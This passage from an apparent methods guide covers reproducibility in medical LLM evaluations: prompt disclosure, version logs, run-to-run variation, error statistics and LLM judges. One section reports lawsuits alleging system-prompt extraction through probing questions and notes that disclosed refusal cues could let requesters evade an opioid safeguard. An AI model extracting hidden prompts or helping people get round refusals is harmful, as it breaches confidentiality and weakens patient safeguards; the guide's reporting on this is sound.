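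Researchers can avoid tuning a prompt to the test cases by developing it on separate ones. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, the researchers assembled prompts from blocks of text, chose the one that performed best on part of their cases and used it on the rest. The telehealth team could develop its prompt on 40 other visits and fix the wording before opening the 200 evaluation visits. Under the REFINE reporting checklist, teams report both the version history and how they divided their data during development.

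A team can also show how much its result depends on the wording of the prompt. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, a study of tubes and catheters on chest X-rays, repeated 103 of its cases with two more prompts and published all three prompts in full. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), on using models to label texts, recommends reporting the whole range of results across several models and prompts.

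*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a method in which researchers register their prompt and analysis in advance, then run them on the next suitable model to be released. They can't tune the prompt on that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register. The method suits general claims about language models better than claims about one medical product, which has to be tested with the model it uses.

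### An honest version log

*LLM Task Prompts*, a 2026 supplement, is a good example of how to record a prompt's history. It belongs to a study in which Claude Sonnet 5 was asked to repeat two published meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of several trials). The supplement lists four versions of the prompts, the runs that used each one and what changed. A provenance column shows which text the author recovered word for word and which they reconstructed from the manuscript's description.

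That column turned out to be necessary because one prompt was originally a reconstruction, and the real text was found only after the author had prepared the manuscript. The reconstruction left out instructions to name the source of each number and to flag suspicious data. It also listed four permitted answers for one field where the real prompt had five, and offered fixed choices for another where the real prompt allowed free text. If the author couldn't reconstruct the prompt accurately, outsiders working from a paraphrase are unlikely to do better.

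The log also contains a mistake that the author chose not to correct. Two sets of runs gave the model different cut-off dates for the literature, and the archive keeps both because its purpose is to record what the author ran. However, a note beside the earlier prompt still describes the instructions in the two versions as identical, although the recovered text shows that they differ. Anyone who corrects one entry in a log should check whether other entries repeat the error.

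### Trade secrets and misuse

Companies have commercial reasons to withhold prompts. Writing a good prompt can take months of work with clinicians, and a competitor could copy it in seconds. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for medical professionals, sued three competitors in 2025 over alleged attempts to obtain its confidential information. In one complaint, it called its system prompt the "crown jewels", according to a column from the law firm Troutman (2025).

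OpenEvidence accused the first competitor, Pathway Medical, of using stolen medical credentials to get into its system and then asking questions designed to make it reveal its instructions (Bloomberg Law, *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*, 2025). Pathway argued that questioning a product through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering (JD Supra). OpenEvidence dropped that case after another defendant, Doximity, bought Pathway. It then settled with Veracity Health, leaving only the suit against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, November 2025).

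The Troutman column raises the question of whether a prompt can still be a trade secret if the model reveals it to users. If competitors can extract a prompt by asking the model for it, withholding it from a journal gives the company less protection than it might hope for. However, the lawsuits may discourage independent researchers from extracting a prompt to check a study.

Disclosing a prompt could also enable misuse. A prompt may list the warning signs that make the system refuse a request for opioids, and someone who has read the list can avoid mentioning them. This is a reason to withhold those lines, but not the instructions for ranking diagnoses. The company can mark each omission and describe its purpose.

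A company that won't publish a prompt can still provide part of the benefit in other ways, such as showing it to a journal's reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewers can check whether the prompt's worked examples include any of the test cases and whether the paper describes the instructions fairly. Later readers have to trust those reviewers, who can't tell whether the company used that prompt in the study unless they also see the logs.

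Escrow is a longer-lasting option, in which the company deposits the prompt with a university or another independent body. That body releases it on a fixed date or under agreed conditions, such as a regulator's request or the company's closure. This protects against the prompt being lost or kept secret indefinitely, but someone has to pay for storage and decide whether the conditions have been met.

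A cheaper option is to publish a hash of the prompt. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a string of 64 characters, and changing even a comma in the file produces a different string. The company prints the string in the paper and releases the prompt later. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. Outsiders could work out a short prompt by hashing guesses, so the company should add random text to the file first. A hash doesn't prove that the prompt produced the published answers, so it should cover the request logs as well as the prompt. The hash is useless if the company never releases the file, so the paper should give a release date.

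The company could also offer an API through which outsiders send their own cases to the tested version. Of these arrangements, only this one lets them measure how the system performs on new patients or reworded questions without seeing the prompt. They still couldn't tell whether the company tuned the prompt on the original test cases, and the API works only while the company keeps that version running and permits independent testing.

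A reasonable compromise would be for the company to give reviewers the full prompt, print its hash in the paper, offer test access for as long as that version runs, and publish the prompt when it retires the version. By then a competitor would gain little from copying the prompt.

### A prompt record to copy

This record is for the invented telehealth study. If a language model grades the answers, its prompt needs a record of its own.

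| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Diagnosis prompt 7, fixed on 27 February 2026; first test run on 2 March |
| System prompt, in full | "You help clinicians review telehealth visits. List the most likely diagnosis first, then two alternatives. Use only the information provided." |
| User template, in full | "Age: {age}. Sex: {sex}. Visit so far: {summary}. Guideline passages: {passages}." |
| Worked examples | Two invented cases, in full in examples.txt |
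| Patient record | Patient's messages and clinician's notes up to the diagnosis, oldest first; a second model summarises them using summary prompt 3, in full in summary.txt |
| Truncation | Software removes the oldest messages from records above 6,000 tokens; 4 of 200 affected |
| Output format | Three labelled diagnoses; one retry if any is missing, then the case counts as a failure |
| Tool description, in full | "Drug-interaction checker: lists known interactions between two named drugs." |
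| Order of steps | Summary, guideline search, diagnosis; no text carried over between patients |
| Joining code | build_request.py, version 1.2; one complete request for an invented patient in sample.txt |
| Development history | Seven versions tried on 40 other visits; version 7 agreed most often with the clinicians; no version run on the 200 test visits before 2 March |
| Provenance | All text exported from the software; nothing retyped, translated or reconstructed |
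| Withheld text | Wording of the self-harm filter; SHA-256 hash in hashes.txt; release on 1 March 2028 |

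## Measuring how much results vary between runs

Judging a re-run requires an estimate of how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The most familiar cause is the random selection of tokens. The model gives each possible next token a score, z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature, T:

P(token) = exp(z/T) ÷ the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens

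If, at a temperature of 1, a model has a 70 percent chance of answering "cystitis" for the woman with burning urination, 25 percent "urethritis" and 5 percent "vaginitis", then at 0.5 these chances become about 88, 11 and 0.5 percent. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. Because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it, one different word near the start can lead to a different diagnosis.

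A seed makes the random selection repeatable, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that it doesn't prevent small numerical differences in the scores. These differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

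On a shared server, the order in which numbers are added depends partly on other customers' requests. The server processes many requests together in a batch, and its software uses different methods for different batch sizes because that is faster. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies this as the main reason that answers vary at temperature 0. The company's researchers found that the calculations in a typical language model don't depend on the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish their work, which was an older explanation for the variation. A server that received exactly the same batches would return the same answers, but customers can't control who else is using it.

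Researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When they rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition stayed the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. The fix makes the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two versions of the fix.

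Thinking Machines Lab's fix doesn't guarantee the same answers on different hardware or software versions. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four open-weight models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One model's accuracy on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 9 points. Each problem counts for 3.3 points on such a short test, whereas the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point on a set of 500 problems.

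Rounding matters most when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another configuration, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent, and the two answers diverged from there. Using 32-bit numbers instead of the common 16-bit ones reduced the share of the 500 problems with diverging answers from over 90 percent to 2.2 percent, but doubled the memory and time required.

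Engineers have since looked for solutions that use fewer computing resources. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits when it is needed. ReproFuse, from *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), is faster than LayerCast and keeps the order of addition the same across processor types. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, which checks only the answers that have to be repeatable and redoes them where necessary.

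Only the people who run the model can use these methods. A hospital that runs an open-weight model itself can use them, and it should also record its processors, batch size, number format and software build, since D'Amario and colleagues saw many answers change on a second computer. A team that uses a commercial API usually can't use them, so it has to measure the variation instead.

It's better to measure variation between runs at the temperature a product uses with patients than to set the temperature to 0. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI programming agents ten times on 500 tasks at two temperatures. The scores varied about as much at 0 as at the higher setting, and one agent's average fell from 31 to 20 percent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that lowering the temperature may turn a case the model gets right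 60 percent of the time into one it always gets right, and a case it gets right 40 percent of the time into one it always gets wrong. Averaging over several runs could have reduced the original variation, but it can't help once every run gives the same answer.

### Wording, meaning and decisions

Two runs can differ in wording, such as "cystitis" versus "bladder infection", or in the decision, such as whether to recommend an antibiotic. Teams need separate measures for these changes because only a change in the decision matters to the patient.

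*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested four small open-weight models and one commercial model on 50 questions from each of two consumer-health collections. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.2. Lexical agreement, the share of answers that matched the most common text, averaged 0.11 to 0.26, where 0.10 means that all ten texts were different. Semantic similarity, a computed estimate of how close the answers were in meaning, was 0.94 to 0.97. For example, one model described a rare bleeding disorder in ten different ways but gave nearly the same content each time.

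The second result is less reassuring than it looks, because this kind of similarity score is high even for answers that differ in important ways. In Buskila's comparison with reference answers, all five models scored about 0.85 for similarity, although an LLM judge's average quality ratings ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. Answers with a similarity score of 0.95 could therefore still give different doses, or one could omit a warning.

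Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) developed a more detailed set of measures for medical models in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*. Following draft FDA guidance, they define repeatability as agreement under the same conditions and reproducibility as agreement under different conditions chosen in advance. Their conditions were five prompts that asked for different styles of diagnostic reasoning.

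They calculate four scores, each from 0 to 1:

- **Semantic repeatability** compares the meaning of repeated answers. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the score is (1 + C)/2, where C is the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings.
- **Semantic reproducibility** uses the same formula, but compares the average embedding for each prompt.
- **Internal repeatability** is 1 − H/log₂(m), where H is the average entropy (spread) of the token probabilities and m is the number of tokens considered at each step. It is high when the model strongly favours one token at a time.
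- **Internal reproducibility** is 1 − D/log₂(m), where D is the average difference in entropy between prompts.

Shyr and colleagues ran three models 100 times with each of five prompts on 518 medical licensing questions and 90 real rare-disease cases, producing 912,000 answers. The scores varied less between prompts on the real cases than on the licensing questions. For ChatGPT-4 on the licensing questions, four of the five prompts showed no significant difference in repeatability between correctly and incorrectly diagnosed cases. But Shyr and colleagues took the correctness labels from an earlier study's answers rather than grading their own 100 runs, so they could have missed a link between repeatability and correctness.

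The internal scores are also a weak guide to clinical decisions. A model could confidently answer "cystitis" with one prompt and "appendicitis" with another and still score 1 for internal reproducibility, because the score compares only the spread of the probabilities.

A more direct method is to convert each answer into a decision, such as a diagnosis code or "emergency: yes", and count the changes. This can show that a system's decisions vary less than its wording. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave 12 models each clinical dilemma ten times at a temperature of 1. Eleven of the models made the same decision all ten times in at least half of the cases. On one test in *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol got the same score on a question more often than it gave exactly the same answer, because the wording varied while the diagnosis labels stayed the same.

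Similar overall scores can also hide changes in individual answers. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), a model called JEV answered 1,273 questions three times. The number it got right varied by at most four, but on 24 questions it did not give the same answer all three times.

The problem is worse for systems that take actions. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models five times on each of 50 tasks, letting them place orders in a simulated patient record. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of these, it placed an order in some runs but not in others. Yet the benchmark marked all five runs as failures in 22 of the 43. Both models were weak, passing under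 a third of their runs, so these rates are little evidence about leading systems, but a pass-or-fail score could hide such variation in any system.

To compare orders, a team needs a rule for when two count as the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues use one measure that ignores timestamps and compares the medication or test code, the dose, the unit, the rate and the route.

| What may change | How to measure it |
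|---|---|
| Wording | Share of runs that match the most common text, ignoring capitals and punctuation |
| Meaning | Average similarity between pairs of answers, with a clinician reading a sample |
| Decision | Share of pairs of runs with different decisions, averaged over cases |
| Order or prescription | The same share, comparing drug, dose, unit and route |
| Overall score | Standard deviation of the score across runs |

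Many studies instead report the flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changed at least once. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a study of AI triage, a system that used web search changed its answer on 13 of 50 scenarios over ten runs. The flip rate is easy to understand, but it rises with the number of runs. A decision as uncertain as a coin toss will change in half of two-run tests and in nearly every ten-run test. The share of differing pairs doesn't have this problem, so Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend it for comparisons between studies.

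### The uncertainty in a score

Suppose a larger telehealth evaluation has n cases and runs each of them k times. Let pᵢ be the chance that the system answers case i correctly, meaning that the answer matches the reference standard. The variance of the mean score, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

Var = Var(pᵢ)/n + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(nk)

This follows from Miller's analysis, where E means the average over cases. The first term comes from the choice of cases, since another set of patients might be easier or harder. The second comes from variation in the system's answers to the same case. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two sources data noise and prediction noise. Running the system more times on the same cases reduces only the prediction noise.

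If a system is tested on 500 cases and always gets 400 right, always gets 50 wrong, and gets each of the other 50 right half the time, its mean score is (400 + 25)/500, or 85 percent.

If another team re-runs the same 500 cases, only the second term matters. The 50 uncertain cases each contribute 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the others contribute nothing, so the average over all 500 is 0.025. Dividing by 500 gives 0.00005, whose square root is about 0.007. A single run's score therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The variances of two runs add, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.0 percentage point.

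Both terms matter if the team wants to know how the system would do on similar patients in general. The average of pᵢ² is 0.825 and the square of the mean is 0.7225, so Var(pᵢ) is 0.1025. With one run, the total variance is 0.000205 + 0.00005, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points. Ten runs reduce this only to 1.45 points. Running about 607 cases once each would be just as precise as the ten runs, which need 5,000 requests.

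In a 2026 report, NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between accuracy on the questions in a test and accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. A paper should state which kind of uncertainty its error bars show.

Treating the 5,000 answers as 5,000 independent cases would give a standard error of 0.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. Visits by the same patient aren't independent either. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions could make the standard error three times as large.

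### When a re-run has failed

Suppose the original team scored 85 percent in one run and a second team scores 81 percent on the same cases. The 4-point drop is four times the 1.0-point standard deviation of the difference between runs, so random variation between runs would almost never produce it. The two results' 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, because each extends more than 3 points either way. But those intervals include variation from the choice of patients, which is the same in both runs, so the overlap doesn't show that the results agree.

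Running the cases more often makes the test stricter. If s is the standard deviation of a single run, and the two teams do a and b runs, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of s × √(1/a + 1/b). For the example:

| Original runs | New runs | Standard deviation of the difference | Range that would include 95 percent of differences if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
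| 1 | 1 | 1.0 points | ±2.0 points |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 points | ±1.1 points |
| 10 | 1 | 0.7 points | ±1.5 points |
| 10 | 10 | 0.3 points | ±0.6 points |

In a real study the team has to estimate s. The simplest method is to calculate the standard deviation of the scores, but this is unreliable with few runs, and Wang recommends using the results for individual cases. For two runs, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is about √d/n, where n is the number of cases and d is the number that changed between right and wrong. In the example about 25 cases would change, and √25/500 is 1 point.

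With enough runs, even a trivial difference will fall outside the range. The teams should therefore agree in advance on the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, say 2 points. They can then calculate the difference between their averages with its 95 percent interval. If the whole interval lies within 2 points of zero, the re-run has succeeded. If the whole interval lies more than 2 points from zero, the re-run has failed. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and they need more runs.

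For example, a drop from 85 to 84 percent is inconclusive with one run each, because the interval for the change is −3 to +1 points. With ten runs each, the interval narrows to −1.6 to −0.4 points. The system has probably become slightly worse, but by less than the agreed limit, so the re-run succeeds.

The second team should also compare the answers case by case, starting with the 400 cases that were right in all ten original runs. A few may now be wrong by chance, since a case that the model gets right 95 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of being right in ten runs in a row. But if 12 of them are now wrong in all ten new runs, something has changed, even if the average is still 85 percent.

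Kappa and McNemar's test are commonly used statistics that are easy to misread when comparing runs. *Assessing diagnostic performance of multimodal AI and human experts*, a study of dental X-rays, used both to compare two rounds of readings. For one system, kappa was 0.787, which the paper describes as moderate to substantial agreement, but the totals imply that only 3 of the system's 120 readings changed between right and wrong. Kappa was fairly low because nearly all the readings were correct, which makes agreement by chance likely. McNemar's test checks whether more cases changed in one direction than in the other, so it can't detect changes that cancel out. A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that the answers were stable.

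A re-run may fail because the model was updated or because the hardware or grader was different, and the failure alone doesn't show the cause. The original team can make the test fairer by spreading its runs over different days and times of day, so that its estimate of variation includes the effects of changing server load.

### How many runs, and what to report

A single run may not be representative. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models support clinical claims with exact quotations, and ran every model three times. On one measure, GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7. The paper's main results use the first run, which had the lowest of these scores.

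Running every case three times is a reasonable minimum for spotting an unstable system, and ten times is better for a published result that others may want to re-run. The number of runs should depend on the smallest difference that matters, and Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating that number in advance with a power analysis. If the budget is limited and the aim is to estimate performance on new patients, extra cases are usually a better use of the money than extra runs.

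Emergencies need more runs than routine cases. If the system misses a particular emergency one time in ten, three runs have a 27 percent chance of showing at least one miss, ten runs have a 65 percent chance and thirty runs have a 96 percent chance. A team could run all 500 cases ten times and the few emergencies thirty times.

When a team compares two models or prompts, it should test both on the same cases and analyse the difference case by case. This paired comparison removes much of the noise, because cases that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. In Wang's example, a test of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference was about 11 points when comparing two separate averages, 8 when the results were paired, and between 2 and 4 when the paired results were also averaged over many runs.

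A report should give the worst run alongside the mean, particularly for safety. Suppose the evaluation includes ten emergencies and the system recognises each of them 90 percent of the time. The average is 90 percent, but if the misses are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one of ten runs will miss three or more of the emergencies. The report also has to state the number of runs, because the worst result tends to get worse as that number grows.

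It's also useful to report how many cases were right in every run, a measure that programmers call pass^k. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34 percent of its tasks on average but only 16 percent in all of five attempts. The telehealth team could report its result like this:

> Over ten runs from 2 to 4 March 2026, the system matched the reference diagnosis in an average of 85.0 percent of 500 visits (95 percent confidence interval for similar visits: 82.2 to 87.8). Scores ranged from 83.8 to 86.2 percent. The system was right in all ten runs for 400 visits, wrong in all ten for 50, and right in some runs and wrong in others for the remaining 50. On average, 25 visits changed between right and wrong from one run to another. Results for every visit and run are in runs.csv.

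## Documenting and checking the grader

Suppose the second team scores the same system at 81 percent instead of 85. The second team's grader may be stricter. To find out, both teams need a record of what they compared the answers with and who made the comparison, plus an estimate of how often each grader was wrong.

### The reference standard

The treating clinician's diagnosis is the easiest reference standard to obtain because it is already in the record. It allows a study to measure concordance but not accuracy, and it can be incomplete. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses*, had GPT-4.1 answer 40 questions that doctors had sent to Stanford specialists, then compared its answers with the specialists' replies. They call each reply a "silver-label answer" and warn against assuming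 that patients received the best possible care. Software split GPT-4.1's answers into separate claims and classed 49 percent of them as not addressed by the specialists' replies. Some of those claims may have been good advice and others mistakes, but the comparison doesn't show which.

An expert panel used to check clinicians' diagnoses can itself be wrong. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, asked pairs of specialists to diagnose 300 patients from the records of a Johannesburg hospital. Senior panels then made new diagnoses in the 20 cases where the AI models and the specialists disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists when both were graded against the new diagnoses. This doesn't show that the models are better in general, because the researchers chose the most disputed cases and the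 senior panels could see both earlier answers. Still, the specialists were probably wrong in some cases where the models had been marked wrong. Researchers should therefore report what the panel members saw, whether they first worked independently and how they settled disagreements.

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer should contain or avoid, such as advice to seek urgent care if a fever develops. Unlike a single reference diagnosis, it can accept several good answers. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, some of which deduct points. An answer gets no credit for a useful point that the rubric's writers left out. If they based the rubric on a guideline, they should record the guideline's version.

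Evidence from the patient's later course depends less on anyone's opinion of the record. A urine culture or a second visit may show that a woman diagnosed with cystitis didn't have it. But many patients with simple complaints never have another test, and those who come back are often the ones who didn't recover, so a study of returning patients alone would overestimate the error rate. Treatment can also hide a mistake, since an antibiotic for cystitis may cure a different infection. The report should state how many patients had follow-up data and how long the follow-up lasted.

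### Physicians and LLM judges

Physicians can recognise a dangerous answer that a rubric doesn't cover, but their time is expensive and studies use few of them. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that panels generally had five or fewer members and often used the researchers' own rubrics. A second team can't apply the same standard without the full grading instructions.

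The question graders are asked also matters. Wu and colleagues asked three physicians which answer they preferred when the AI and the specialist had given equivalent advice. One physician chose the AI's answer in 82 percent of cases and another in 12.5 percent. The answer to a question such as "Would these two answers lead to the same treatment?" depends less on personal taste.

Physicians often disagree even when they grade against written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians had judged whether an answer met a criterion, and found disagreement in 22.5 percent. Differences in general leniency explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in grades, so replacing the harshest graders would have helped little. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation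 lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer cases might reduce disagreement, although missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3 percent of it.

An LLM judge, which Doctronic also used, can grade far more answers than physicians have time for. Bassett and colleagues needed over 10,000 evaluations and used a jury of three models from different companies. But a judge can vary and change just as the system under test can, so it needs an equally detailed record. When Bassett and colleagues repeated some of the grading 30 times, their judges sometimes split evenly between scores of 3 and 4. The paper dates all the grading to October 2025, but some of it must have happened later, because the jury graded a GPT-5.1 snapshot from 13 November.

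The record should also include requests that the judge refused. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports that OpenAI's filters blocked every request to grade one set of answers with GPT-5.5. A different judge had to grade that set, so its scores weren't directly comparable with the rest.

| What to disclose | Physicians | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Specialty, experience, ties to the company, any part in writing the rubric | Provider, snapshot, access route, settings, dates |
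| Instructions | Full grading guide, examples and any training session | Full prompt, examples and the code that reads the verdict |
| Scale | Every permitted grade and its meaning | The same, plus any later conversion of the scores |
| Blinding | Whether they could see the source of each answer, other people's grades or the judge's verdict | Whether the prompt named the source, and the order of the answers |
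| Number | Graders per answer and how they settled disagreements | Judges per answer, runs per judge and how the team combined them |
| Agreement | Between graders, before any discussion | Between runs, between judges and with physicians |
| Missing grades | Answers they skipped or couldn't grade | Refusals, timeouts and unreadable verdicts |

### What kappa measures

Two graders will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much they agree beyond that:

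κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two physicians decide whether each of 100 AI diagnoses matches the reference standard:

| | Physician B: match | Physician B: no match |
|---|---|---|
| Physician A: match | 84 | 6 |
| Physician A: no match | 6 | 4 |

Two graders agree on 88 of 100 answers. Each marks 90 percent as matches, so if they graded at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

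If each physician had instead marked half the answers as matches and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.76, more than twice as high as in the first case. Gwet's AC1, a similar statistic that is less sensitive to this problem, would be 0.85 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, reports both statistics because some of the behaviours it grades are rare and others are very common. A paper can avoid the problem by printing the four counts, from which readers can calculate any of these figures.

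Raw agreement can make a poor judge look reliable. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested possible judges on 6,853 HealthBench grades. Physicians had marked 77 percent of the criteria as met. A judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77 percent of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

A high kappa doesn't show that the graders are right, because they may all make the same mistake. Two physicians who read only the record will both accept "cystitis" for the woman who turns out to have chlamydia. Language models can share mistakes too. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the patient's last message from HealthBench conversations, then checked whether the models' answers acknowledged that information was missing. Four LLM judges graded the answers and agreed moderately well (kappa 0.65). On a sample of 50 answers,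 the judges credited between 66 and 84 percent, while two independent clinicians credited 52 and 70 percent. The judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the other clinician's figure was within their range, so the size of the judges' error depends partly on which clinician is the standard.

### How a judge's errors change the score

A judge can reject a true match or accept a false one. Its sensitivity is the share of true matches that it marks as matches, and its specificity is the share of true non-matches that it marks as non-matches. Suppose the AI system's diagnosis truly matches the clinician's in 425 of 500 visits, or 85 percent. The expected results from two judges would be:

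| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| True matches accepted, of 425 | 391 | 416.5 |
| False matches accepted, of 75 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Reported concordance | 79.7 percent | 86.3 percent |

The same answers would score about 80 percent with one judge and 86 percent with the other. Repeated runs wouldn't reveal the problem, because each judge would make errors at the same rate in every run.

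If a team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards to the true figure:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For judge A this is (0.797 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.92 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.85. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. They also show that a judge overstates true scores below (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity) and understates those above it. This threshold is 56 percent for judge A and 91 percent for judge B, so when the true figure is 85 percent, judge A understates it and judge B overstates it.

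The correction adds uncertainty because a team has to estimate the two error rates from answers that people have also graded. Suppose people grade 200 other answers, of which 170 are true matches. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected result for judge A would be 85 percent, plus or minus about 6 points. The human grades alone would give 85 percent, plus or minus about 5 points, so in this example the judge adds work without making the estimate more precise. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of visits, the margin would still be nearly 5 points, and a more accurate judge would help more.

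The formula also depends on the human grades being correct. If physicians accept a wrong diagnosis, the corrected score will include their mistake. When sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, the judge is little better than guessing, and small errors in estimating them cause large changes in the corrected score. The formula can also give impossible results. For example, a score of 99 percent from judge B would be corrected to 101 percent, which Lee and colleagues would cut to 100.

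Finally, a judge may make different errors with different systems. Suppose two products both have a true score of 85 percent, but the judge is as strict as judge A with one and as lenient as judge B with the other. Applying the same correction to both would leave a false difference between their scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers justify using the same calibration for several models. The same problem can arise with groups of patients, for instance if the judge is less accurate on complicated cases.

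### How closely LLM judges agree with clinicians

HealthBench's standard grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas report that it reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' grades. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one number from 0 to 1, and macro F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met". A grader that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, 55 to 75 percent of the time. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for one physician on these criteria.

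Other models can also serve as the grader, but changing the grader changes the scores. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical models, reports a macro F1 of 0.698 for the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for physicians when each was compared with the others. Still, compared with the scores OpenAI had published using the original grader, its HealthBench scores for one model were 6.4 points lower on one part of the test and higher on others, so no single adjustment could make the two sets comparable. A stronger model isn't necessarily closer to physicians. In the *MAM-AI* comparison, GPT-5 marked criteria as met nearly 19 points less often than physicians did, while the open-weight gpt-oss-120b was only 3.8 points below them.

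This will soon matter for everyone who uses HealthBench, because OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027. Researchers who saved their models' answers can regrade them with a new judge, but those who kept only the scores will have no fair way to compare them with later results.

The Stanford study by Wu and colleagues is closer to the telehealth example, because its judges decided whether an AI answer agreed with a specialist's. The best of four judges, DeepSeek R1, reached a kappa of 0.75 against the majority vote of three physicians. In the abstract, Wu and colleagues call this comparable to the physicians' own agreement of 0.69 to 0.90, but those figures are inflated because they compare each physician with a majority that includes their own vote. Pairs of physicians reached only 0.34 to 0.59, while DeepSeek R1 reached 0.55 to 0.65 with individual physicians, so the fairer comparison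 is more favourable to it. The evidence is still limited, because there were only 40 cases, the confidence interval for 0.75 runs from 0.47 to 0.90, and DeepSeek R1 may have scored highest of the four partly by chance.

In the Johannesburg study, the jury's scores averaged about one point lower than the expert panels' on a five-point scale. Bassett and colleagues converted the jury's scores to the panels' scale using isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls. This method forces the average difference to zero, so the matching averages aren't evidence that the jury was right. The correlation between the jury's and the panels' rankings of the diagnoses is better evidence. It was 0.68 for diagnostic accuracy and 0.52 for safety. The correlations for a second human panel, which regraded 30 diagnoses, were only 0.40 and 0.29.

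But the conversion raised the scores towards the maximum of 5, which reduced the gap between the best and worst from 29 to 13 percent. The share of the hospital's own diagnoses that counted as a serious safety risk fell from 22 percent to under 3 percent, partly because the researchers used a stricter cut-off for the converted scores. Bassett and colleagues publish both sets of scores, and other teams that calibrate a judge should do the same.

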